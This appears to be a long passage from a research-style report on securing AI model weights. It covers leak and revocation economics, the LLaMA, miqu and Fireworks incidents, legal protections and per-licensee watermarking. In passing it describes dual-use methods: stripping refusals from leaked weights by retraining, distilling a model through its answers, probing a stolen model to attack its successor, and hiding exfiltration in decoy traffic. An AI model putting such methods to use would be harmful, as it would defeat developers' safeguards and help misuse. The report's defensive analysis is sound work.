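Gekker and colleagues go further and propose a dedicated device called a secure weight module (SWM), which would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. Ordinary protected servers rely on dozens of hardware and software components, and a fault in one of them can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions, and it would do little besides accept questions and return answers.

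In one version of the design, write-once memory holds the weights. Fixed connections carry them to the processor, and no connection leads from the memory to the outside. A separate monitor checks that the chip performs only permitted operations, and the case erases the module's secrets if it detects intrusion. Banks already keep their keys in sealed modules of this kind, but those modules do fairly simple work, while an SWM would have to contain the equivalent of a full GPU.

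Nobody has built an SWM yet. The agenda, which draws on the views of more than twenty experts, ranks SWMs eighth in importance among its priorities and confidential computing fourth. According to the agenda, the complete module is expected to be several years from production, and estimates for developing tamper resistance that could withstand the best-equipped governments range from 18 months to 4 years. The stated goal is to keep the slowdown below 10 percent, but this has not been measured.

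Even a perfect case would not hide the model's answers. Someone who collects enough of them can train another model to behave similarly, which is called distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in the answers, adding a little noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they regard the problem as unsolved. Hiding all the detail would also make the model less useful to honest customers.

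The agenda also leaves open who would create, hold and replace an SWM's keys. In today's protected hardware, the chip maker does this by default. A developer that wants to revoke a sealed copy therefore depends partly on the chip maker, which may consider the attack out of scope.

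## What revocation and rotation can mean once weights are readable

After someone copies the decrypted weights from a licensee's machine, the developer can still change its keys, end the licensee's contract and release a better model, but the copied weights will work as well as before.

### A leaked key and a leaked model compared

| | Player key | Secret of a sealed copy | Readable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
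| What has leaked | A few bytes that unlock a disc's own key | A few bytes that unlock one encrypted file | The model itself |
| What the holder still needs from the owner | Discs with an entry for the key | The encrypted file | Nothing |
| What a replacement protects | Discs pressed later | Later versions locked with the new secret | Later models, until one of them leaks |
| Who loses from revocation | Everyone with that player, and the pirates | The licensee, and a thief who doesn't yet have the file | The licensee only |
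| How many leaked copies matter | One published copy serves everybody until the industry drops the key | One, together with the file | One |

Most of these differences arise because a key is useless without something to unlock, while a model with readable weights runs without anything more from its developer.

Revoking access to a leaked model also hurts different people than revoking a DVD key did. Dropping Xing's key hurt the owners of Xing's player, but it also inconvenienced pirates. If a developer cuts off a hospital after its model leaks from there, the doctors lose access while the thief still has the model. The developer may still be right to cut the hospital off, because the next version could leak from there too.

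The studios' losses grew with the number of people who copied films, but a single copy of a model lets its holder do anything the model can do. Further copies let more people do the same and make a recall harder, because the developer would have to find every one.

### New keys, a cancelled contract and a retrained model

Suppose a technician at the hospital copies the decrypted weights to a portable drive on 3 March, and the developer finds out on 10 March.

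The developer first changes its keys, re-encrypting its stored files and using a new key for the hospital's next version. This is sensible because the technician may have taken the old key too. But the weights on the drive are unencrypted, so running them doesn't require a key.

Next, the developer ends the contract. The hospital has to stop using the model and delete its copy, and the key server refuses requests from the hospital's machines. The contract does not bind a stranger who buys the drive from the technician. A court might order the buyer to delete the file, but the developer would have to find him first and then take his word that he had deleted it.

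Finally, the developer retrains the model, perhaps to remove a dangerous ability. This changes only the developer's own list of numbers. People with hosted access get the new version the same day, and the hospital would have received it with its next update. The list on the drive stays as it was on 3 March, including any ability the retraining removed.

### A partner's copy counts as a release

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) treats giving a licensee a copy under contract much more like publication than like hosted access. The paper responds to draft European guidelines on when data counts as anonymous. A company that wants to share a model trained on personal data has to judge whether the recipient could use it to learn something about a particular person. That judgement can go out of date because attack methods improve.

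A company that hosts a model can respond by changing or closing the service, but a company that has published the weights cannot. Brännvall and colleagues write that a model shared with a known partner under contract is "in the same position". Even an honest partner may later obtain additional information, for example through a data breach, and the weights may then reveal more about people than they did when they were handed over.

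In one scenario, a person withdraws consent after a company has released its model. The company can retrain the model without her data, but this is expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods try to remove her influence without full retraining, but it is hard to verify that they have worked, and removing some records can leave other people's more exposed. Even successful removal produces a new model, which needs its own assessment, while copies of the old model still contain whatever it retained about her.

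The comparison with publication slightly understates what contracts can do. An honest partner will probably delete a file when asked, while nobody can ask everyone who has downloaded a public one. But the developer has to trust that the partner has found every backup, and deletion comes too late if a copy has already leaked. Brännvall and colleagues are therefore right about what a developer can enforce. They conclude that any protection for published weights has to be in place before release, and the same applies to a partner's copy.

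They also point out that closing a hosted service does not take back the answers it has already given. Anyone who saved those answers can study them years later with a better method.

### Newer models as a form of rotation

Leading developers replace their models every few months, but a new model does not necessarily make a stolen one obsolete. Routine replacement may therefore not work as rotation, and the developer may still need to respond to the leak itself.

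Releasing new models partly works as rotation. A thief who took a model in March does not get the abilities of the June model, just as Xing's key did not open films released after the studios stopped using it. A company that stole the model to sell it would soon have trouble finding customers. The studios also relied on new releases to limit their losses, as Felten and Halderman showed with their model.

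But the old key lost its use for new films because those films were made so that it could not decrypt them. The March model can still do in June everything it could do in March. It may even help an attacker find weaknesses in its successor. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious users can study an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A leaked model would presumably be even more useful for this, because a developer's successive models are often closely related. Its holder can test attacks on it unobserved for as long as he likes, then try the successful ones on the hosted version. Properly rotated keys do not have this problem, because a random new key is unrelated to the old one.

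The value of a leaked model can mean either its relative value or its absolute capability. Its relative value is what the holder can do that others cannot, and this falls as better models go on sale or open-weight models catch up. Its absolute capability is the set of tasks it can perform, which does not shrink. A competitor cares mostly about relative value, while a criminal with a particular crime in mind cares about absolute capability, because a model that could help him last year can still help him now.

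### How long a leak adds to what is public

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166 by October 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

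As a rough illustration using these figures, suppose a closed model scores 170, level with the best closed models, and its weights leak on the day of its release. Suppose also that the best closed score keeps rising by 14 points a year and that open-weight models stay four months behind, or 4.7 points at that rate.

| Months after the leak | Leaked model | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Leaked model's lead over the open one |
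|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 170.0 | 165.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 170 | 172.3 | 167.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 170 | 174.7 | 170.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 170 | 184.0 | 179.3 | −9.3 |
| 24 | 170 | 198.0 | 193.3 | −23.3 |

If open-weight models are *L* months behind, then *t* months after the leak the stolen model leads them by

14 × (*L* − *t*) / 12

points. The lead disappears after *L* months, however fast the whole field is moving. From then on, the leak adds nothing to what anyone can download, at least by this measure. The leaked model's own score stays at 170 throughout.

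How long the lead lasts depends on the model's age when it leaks. If the model had been on sale for three months, the lead would last only one more month. If it leaked five months before its planned release, and was five months ahead of everything on sale, the lead would last nine months. The second case is realistic because developers test their models privately before selling them.

The lag is hard to measure precisely. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, and its weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1 did. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the gap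 "resets every release cycle". On 1 September the gap was 5 points on Epoch AI's index, or a little over four months at the usual rate.

Epoch AI's own average gap was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. Its estimate was four months, partly because progress was faster than usual at the time. Its scores for the best closed models rose at about 20 points a year between November 2025 and April 2026.

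All these lags may also be too short for the purpose. Raschka measures back from an open-weight model to the first closed model that did as well, but the owner of a leaked model needs to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match its own. The two measures can differ because models improve in jumps. Epoch AI's scores suggest that open-weight models took about nine months to match OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and about eight months each to match GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so these times could be wrong by a couple of months, but they are still well above four months.

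An average score can also hide a longer lead in the ability that matters most. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure using a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of about seven months in judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

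A leaked leading model would therefore probably stay ahead of what is public for two to nine months, or possibly longer if it leaked before its release or had some unusual ability.

### What remains after open models catch up

Four months after the leak in the illustration, the stolen model has no lead over the best open-weight one, because everyone can now download a model that scores 170. This makes the stolen copy less valuable, but it doesn't make anyone safer from what such a model can do.

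Bengio and colleagues define a model's marginal risk as the extra danger from releasing it, beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. They caution that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if the marginal risk of each one seems acceptable. Leaks can add up in the same way. Even a leaked model only four months ahead of the public ones deprives defenders of four months to prepare. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI already considers the narrowing gap a problem because it leaves less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. The later release of a better public model also doesn't undo harm done in those four months, such as the theft of money from a bank.

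How much less dangerous a leaked model becomes over time depends on the target. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find fewer in a program whose developers have since checked it with a better model. It could still be effective against a hospital or water company that hasn't installed the fixes. In this case, newer models reduce the harm an old one can do by improving the defences, but the old model remains as capable as before.

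Other targets do not improve in this way. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that help with biological weapons would be just as deadly in 2035 as today, while the safeguards on a model from 2026 will by then be trivial to defeat. The post gives no data, and vaccines or better screening of laboratory orders could reduce this danger somewhat. But its basic point is sound, since releasing a safer model does not change the old one. The danger to personal data may even grow, because if the weights retain details of people in the training data, better extraction methods will work on an old copy too.

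### Reasons to think weights are easier to contain

Comparing a leaked model to a DVD key can also overstate the harm of the leak, because a model is much larger and so harder to spread. A CSS key is five bytes long, short enough for a newspaper to print in verse. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, or 560 billion times the size of the key, and few people have room for it on a laptop.

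Size is an obstacle while the thief is still inside the data centre, because the owner can watch for large transfers and limit how much data leaves. CloakLM uses meaningless traffic to exploit this. Once the file is out, size is mostly a nuisance. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 2.8 terabytes in a little over six hours, about as long as the studios' expert took to swap two films in 2000. Many licensed models are also much smaller, especially those made for phones and other devices.

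Large models also need expensive hardware. Just holding 2.8 terabytes of weights in memory takes 35 NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. DeCSS could run on any home computer from 2000. Most people therefore can't run a very large leaked model on their own machines, but they can rent time on somebody else's. A foreign government or a competing AI company probably has the chips already. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device, so how much protection the hardware requirement gives depends heavily on which model leaks.

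Hardware gives governments a possible means of control that the film studios never had. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A cloud company could likewise refuse to run a model it knew was stolen. This is the best argument for containment, but the company has to recognise the model, which its user may have renamed or retrained, and nobody can withdraw chips from a thief who owns them. Such measures make the leaked copy harder to use, but they do not revoke it.

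A third argument is that a stolen model receives no updates, so its knowledge ends with its training and the developer won't fix its faults. This matters less for a model than for ordinary software, which tends to stop working with new devices and files. A model mainly reads text, which changes little over time, and its holder can give it recent documents or train it further. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model do more calculation before it answers. A thief can apply at least some of these to old weights, including techniques that other people publish after the theft. The missing updates are also a problem for everybody else, because they include the developer's improvements to the safeguards.

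Weights might also leak without the software around them. A commercial AI product includes programs that let the model search the web, use other software and work through long tasks, and the thief may have none of these. If the developer has kept the model's design secret, the thief may not even know how to arrange the weights. This could delay someone who has copied raw memory from a chip, but it matters less if the leak comes from a licensee. The licensee needs working software to run the model, and the thief can take that too, as the DVD hackers took both the key and the decryption procedure from Xing's player.

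The thief can replace much of the missing software with publicly available tools, though the result may be less useful than the commercial product. The missing software probably also includes the developer's filters for harmful requests and answers, which the thief has no reason to replace.

### Reasons to think weights are worse

Unlike a film, a model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can try to undo this by training the model on examples of the behaviour its developer wanted to prevent. Bengio and colleagues consider safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and the same should be true of a leaked copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about downloaded weights, whose developer cannot force anyone to keep the safeguards in place.

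Some models can be misused without alteration. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. But it was well behind the leading American models at such work, and a model's abilities limit the harm it can do without safeguards. OpenAI made a similar argument for its own open-weight models in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company had trained versions of them for harmful uses and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

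That reassurance is weaker for a leaked closed model. Its developer may have kept the weights private because the model is more capable, and may have relied on filters and monitoring instead of removing dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, but potentially with none of the mitigations. Someone who publishes a model lawfully can at least test it for such risks before release, and has a reputation to protect.

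Size, cost and missing software all limit how many people can use a leaked model. For a film studio, a similar limit would be nearly as good as revocation, because a film that only fifty people can copy hardly affects sales. But the risk to an AI developer depends on who those people are, since obstacles that stop a curious student may barely hinder an intelligence agency. The agency also has no reason to put the file on a website where the developer might notice it.

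Hardware still limits what a single holder can do with a model. Running it for millions of users takes far more chips than running it for a small team, so a thief with a few dozen chips could not operate at that scale. This limit matters for harms that require volume, such as mass fraud, but much less if the thief needs only a few good answers or wants to learn how a competitor built its model.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues seem to have had such thieves in mind, since their first priority was a national strategy to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Retaliation can't retrieve a stolen copy, so the threat of it has to prevent the theft.

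## What happened when weights leaked from licensees

Meta's language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting requests for copies. In January 2024, somebody at a customer of the French company Mistral posted online a Mistral model known as miqu. In October 2026, intruders reached some weights at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, although it is less clear what they took.

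| | LLaMA | miqu | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the copy | Researchers approved by Meta | A customer with early access | Fireworks, for its own customers |
| Terms | Noncommercial research licence | Not public | Not public |
| How it escaped | Somebody put it on a file-sharing network | The customer's employee posted it | Intruders used Fireworks' internal credentials |
| What the owner or host did | Sent copyright notices | Asked for credit | Replaced credentials and told customers |
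| Whether copies remained | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in several sizes up to 65 billion weights. Approved applicants could download the weights under a noncommercial research licence. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's plan to judge requests from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. The restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

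Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that on 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous discussion forum. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so the owner has no central website to contact. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Members of 4chan soon reported running the model on their own machines.

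Meta had given approved researchers readable copies, so nobody had to break any encryption. When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it and wrote that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That statement leaves open whether an approved researcher posted the files or somebody got them under false pretences.

Meta then tried to have the copies removed. Within days it had asked for the removal of one user's copy, and Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing website Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project named llama-dl, which other users had copied. Meta's agent had reviewed a sample of these copies and believed that all or most of them infringed as much as the original. Because there were more than a hundred copies, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects in the network.

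The projects probably didn't contain the model, so removing them didn't recall it. GitHub normally rejects files larger than 100 megabytes, and the "dl" in the name suggests a program for downloading the weights from somewhere else. Meta also complained in its notice about "facilitating the downloading" of its property, which would cover such a program. So Meta mostly removed directions to the model, much as Kaplan's ban on links removed directions to DeCSS, and people could still share the torrent without GitHub.

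Three months later, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosted access or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment of Meta's own.

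The senators' criticism of the vetting seems fair, given that the vetting failed within a week. They had less evidence of harm. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a message asking someone for money while posing as their son, which ChatGPT refused to do. A fraudster can write such a message without help, although a model could produce many more of them.

In July 2023 Meta published a better model, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use. After that, people had little reason to look for the leaked one. Some users later said the leak had led Meta to publish Llama 2, but Meta may already have been moving toward open models. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered them key to the company's commercial success.

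### Miqu, January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024 a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests. In one test only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked the model deliberately, because the company had recently released Mixtral as a torrent before formally announcing it.

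Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak a few days later. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to all its chips, so that it could quickly offer a model to a few selected customers. It finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

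Mensch did not name the customer or describe its contract, but he wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the terms may not have been strict. The customer evidently had a readable copy, since its employee posted one that strangers could run.

The copy was quantised, meaning each weight was stored less precisely to save space. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only 35 at half a byte. Quantisation usually makes a model slightly worse, but lets many more people run it. Within days somebody had converted miqu back to a more precise format. This can't restore the lost detail, but it makes the model easier to retrain. Maxime Labonne, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, expected improved versions to follow. Conversion also makes copies harder to find, because a website that blocks files identical to the original wouldn't block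 the converted one.

The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a copy to its recipient. It did not stop anyone from using the model, and Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer.

Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to have the leaked model removed. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. He may have accepted the leak because the model was old, the publicity was flattering, and a request for removal would probably have failed. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, one user asked Hugging Face to take the model down out of respect for Mistral. Others answered that they would upload it again or share it as a torrent, and one told him to "report your ethical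 considerations to my download folder". Even if most of them didn't follow through, one new copy would have been enough to keep the model available.

The leak probably did Mistral little harm. In February 2024, about a month later, it released a stronger model, Mistral Large, through hosted access, which gave customers a reason to pay even if they had downloaded miqu. A leak would have been worse for a company whose best model got out on the day it was finished, or whose model was dangerous.

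### Whether copyright covers weights

Meta's notice to GitHub stated that Meta owned the copyright in LLaMA, but GitHub's removal of the projects does not show that this was correct. American law shields a website from liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material after a proper notice, so a website has good reason to comply before checking the claim. Meta's agent stated under penalty of perjury only that it had authority to act for the owner. A user who objects can send a counter-notice, and the website may then restore the material unless the company sues. Notices therefore work best against people who don't want to go to court.

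If somebody did contest Meta's copyright claim, Meta might well lose. American copyright protects original expression by a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that the author must be human, in a case about a picture made by an AI system. People choose the training data and write the training program, but a computer calculates the weights, and no engineer decides that a particular one should be 0.013. The cost of training doesn't help Meta either, because the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not create a copyright. Weights are also closer to a working part than to a text, and copyright excludes methods and systems.

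The best reply is that ordinary computer programs are functional too, and copyright protects them. It protects even the chip instructions that a machine translates from a programmer's source code, though no person wrote them directly. A developer could argue that its weights follow from its own choices in the same way. The analogy is rather strained, because the instructions closely follow what the programmer wrote, while the weights depend largely on what millions of other people wrote. The question is open, and neither the LLaMA leak nor the miqu leak led to a ruling on it.

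Meta's position was also awkward because, according to a Business Insider report cited in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the company had used copyright to protect Llama while opposing other people's copyright claims. A company can believe without contradiction that it may train on books without permission and that it owns the resulting model. But insisting that the weights contain none of the books' expression makes it harder for Meta to explain whose expression they do contain.

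Whether weights are copyrighted also matters for sealed copies. The law that the studios used against DeCSS forbids distributing tools that break the protection on copyrighted works. If weights are not copyrighted, a developer may be unable to use that law against someone who distributes a tool for opening sealed models, unless the same protection also covers software or other copyrighted material.

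### Whether weights remain a trade secret

Trade-secret law does not require an author. The owner has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and that the information is valuable because others don't have it. Weights in a guarded data centre should qualify fairly easily. A licensee's copy can qualify too, if the contract requires secrecy and the developer enforces it.

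A trade secret claim becomes much weaker after a public leak. In the Bunner case, three and a half months of publication were enough to defeat it, and miqu was on a popular website and linked from 4chan on its first day. A defendant could also question how carefully the owner had guarded its secret. He could point out that Meta's approval process lasted only a week, or quote Mistral's chief executive on distributing the model "quite openly".

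A trade-secret claim is more useful against a thief who keeps the model to himself. If a competitor obtains a licensee's copy and uses it, the weights are still secret from everyone else, and if the developer finds out, a court can order the competitor to stop. The developer can also sue the employee who leaked the model, and perhaps the customer, for breaking a contract or misusing the secret. That could deter the next employee, but anyone who had already downloaded the file would still have it.

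Copyright would suit a public leak better than trade secrecy, because publication does not end it. But the developer's copyright claim may never have been valid, and its secrecy claim may have expired after the leak, so it could be left with neither.

### The Fireworks breaches, October 2026

Fireworks mainly runs open-weight models for its more than 10,000 customers, and also offers tools for training models. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's first bulletin, which reported that the intruder had reached passwords and access keys stored by a limited number of customers. Fireworks had no evidence at that point that anybody had accessed customers' models or datasets.

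Fireworks corrected this on 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks. It reported that the October breach had also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David gives the last item as "incomplete model weights".

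Another breach had begun in the meantime, on 23 October, when attackers got into a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used this access to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which exposed more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what the hackers accessed, but does not mention weights.

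None of this shows that anyone obtained a usable model. Claims Journal reports that the breach "impacted" the models, which could mean that the intruders copied them or only that they could have. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, has a heading that describes the weights as leaked, but the text below it lists them only among the data that the intruders accessed.

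The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean part of a finished model, which might not run without the missing layers, or a full set of weights saved partway through training, which would run, though perhaps not very well. 杨 uses a Chinese word for "unfinished", which fits a model still in training, but this may just be one way of translating Fireworks' phrase. The public accounts do not identify the models' owners. Fireworks mostly works with open-weight models, so its customers' own models are probably often retrained versions of public ones, and stealing one of those would reveal less than stealing a leading closed model.

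The attackers may not have been looking for weights. Fireworks linked them to a criminal trade in stolen access to language models, known as LLMjacking, in which thieves use a company's login and the company is billed. Greig reports that Google's security researchers had seen such charges exceed $100,000 in a day and reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The owner can end this kind of theft by cancelling the login.

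Cancelling a login also takes time if the company that issued it does not know about the theft. According to David's timeline, Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, and somebody used its credentials to read Uber's data on 7 October. The data included details of drivers' licences. Uber's own alarms did not go off, because the credentials were valid. Uber learned of the problem from its provider on 9 October and cut the connection.

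The coding company Cursor had a different problem. A key that it had given Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents, and some of those records contained further credentials. Somebody used these to replace an extension in Cursor's online marketplace with a tampered version, which stayed available for about 11 hours on 29 October. Revoking the key given to Fireworks would not have disabled the credentials that the attacker had already found with it. (David notes that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion was behind all these incidents.)

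Fireworks has since replaced the affected credentials, restricted access to its systems and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. These are sensible measures against another breach, but the intruders still have any weights they may have copied.

### How many thefts there have been

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although the LLaMA and miqu leaks were well known by then. They probably distinguish theft from leaks. Meta and Mistral had willingly given copies to outsiders, and in each case a recipient apparently passed one on. Theft in the narrower sense requires an intruder, or an insider at the developer, to take weights that the developer had not handed over.

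Knowing whether a licensee leaked the weights or an outsider stole them helps an owner decide what to guard against, but it doesn't change what the owner can do afterwards. Meta could not have recalled LLaMA any more easily if an outsider had stolen the weights.

If Fireworks' investigation shows that the intruders copied the incomplete weights, the incident would count as a theft even in the narrow sense, from a company that was holding the weights for its customers. The investigation was still going on in mid-November 2026, and Fireworks had not confirmed by then that they did. So the public record up to early December 2026 contains two clear leaks by recipients and one possible theft from a host.

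This record probably understates the problem. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu wanted others to have them, and posted them where thousands of enthusiasts would notice. An intelligence agency that stole a model would keep quiet, and the victim might never find out or choose not to announce it, so the absence of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

Two leaks also don't show how risky it is to give a licensee a copy, because developers rarely publish how many organisations have received one. A single leak would make such access look reckless if Meta had approved 50 applicants, but would be surprisingly few if it had approved 5,000. Even a known leak rate would apply only to readable copies, because neither leak involved the protected hardware that developers can now use to keep a licensee's own staff away from the weights.

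### Withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has far more control. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

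The company only had to stop answering customers' requests, without searching for copies or persuading anyone to delete them. Stanford researchers could likewise shut down Alpaca, a chatbot they had built from LLaMA. The two senators mention that it went offline shortly after its release because it had given false and troubling answers. Meta could not shut down the leaked LLaMA model in the same way.

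This control means that customers can lose a model through no fault of their own. Owners of Xing's player had a similar problem when new films stopped working, except that Anthropic's customers got their models back. A hospital with a readable copy could have kept running the model despite a failure or a government order at the developer's end. A law-abiding hospital would presumably have obeyed an order to stop using the model, but the Commerce Department would have had to inspect its computers to be sure.

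## What can be arranged before a copy is handed over

A developer that can't take back a leaked model has to protect it before handing over a copy. It can mark each copy so that a leaked one can be traced to its source, keep part of the model on its own servers, limit how fast data can leave the building where the model is stored, or give a less capable model to fewer organisations.

### Tracing a leak to its source

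Two years before the DVD industry adopted CSS, *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) proposed a way to find the source of a leak when many people have access to the same secret data. A pay-television subscriber, for example, might copy the keys in her decoder and sell them. The paper suggested giving each subscriber a different set of keys, which would both decrypt the broadcast and identify her.

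Suppose a broadcaster splits the key to a film into three parts, and a decoder needs all three. The broadcaster encrypts four copies of each part, each with a different key, numbered 1 to 4, and gives each subscriber one key for each part. Twelve keys are enough for 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different sets. Subscriber A gets 1-3-2, B gets 1-4-4 and C gets 2-3-1. If the police seize a pirate decoder containing 1-3-2, the keys came from A.

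A and B could combine their keys to build a decoder with 1-4-2, a set neither of them holds. But the decoder needs three keys, so one of them must have supplied at least two. A and B each match it in two places, and C in none. An innocent subscriber with random keys would match in two or more places about 16 percent of the time. That is far too often to justify accusing anybody, so a real scheme needs many more parts. The search that Princeton CITP described for AACS is a later form of tracing.

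*Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* gives DeCSS as an example of the piracy that tracing is meant to discourage. In 1999, however, the industry would have learned little from tracing the leaked key, because Hoy could already recognise it as Xing's. The industry could not tell which customer had taken the key, because every copy of the player contained it, and a decrypted film did not show whose player had opened it. A different mark in each copy would have addressed both problems. A readable model needs a mark for the same reason as a film, since a leaked copy would not otherwise show which licensee it came from.

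### Writing a mark into the weights and reading it back

A model has billions of weights, and small changes to them barely affect its answers, so a developer can hide a number in the changes. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) uses a private key to select groups of weights and assign a plus or minus sign to each weight. The developer then adds up the weights in a group using these signs. A positive total can stand for 1 and a negative total for 0.

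Suppose a group's weights are 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and their signs are +, −, − and +. The total is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which stands for 1. To write a 0, the developer moves each weight by 0.10 in whichever direction lowers the total. The weights become 0.20, 0, 0.30 and −0.05, and the total becomes −0.15. With a larger group, each weight can move much less. Later changes to the weights also tend to cancel out in the total, unless the person making them knows the signs.

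The owner of the key can read the mark without the original model. Several companies can add marks to the same model, which is useful if a licensee retrains it and passes it on to its own customers. Zhang and colleagues report that the earlier marks stayed readable through several rounds of retraining.

A developer with thousands of licensees also needs a quick way to make new copies. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) prepare 64 small sets of weight changes in advance. Each licensee has a 16-position code with four possible values at each position, and each set stands for one value at one position. To make a copy, the developer adds the 16 sets that match the licensee's code to the original weights. The 64 sets allow 4^16 codes, or about 4.3 billion. For two of the models, preparing the sets took 1.3 and 2.1 hours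 on a single chip, and making each new copy took 0.6 or 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

The method works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each piece of text. Each position in the code has a secret phrase. When the developer enters the phrase, the changed weights direct it to a particular expert, which reveals the value at that position. A developer that has the suspect copy can also subtract the original weights from it and calculate which of the 64 sets are present. If the thief offers the model only as an online service, the developer has to rely on the model's answers.

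The researchers tested five models with about 7 to 30 billion weights each. They made 50 marked copies of each model and read every position of the code correctly. With 10,000 licensees, they still identified the right one every time. Using only the text of each copy's answers to 128 questions, they recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 tests.

The marked copies kept 96.9 percent of the original accuracy on average across four kinds of task, and Liu and colleagues call the loss negligible. But one model's score on programming problems fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent, which a customer might notice.

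### Further training, compression and merging

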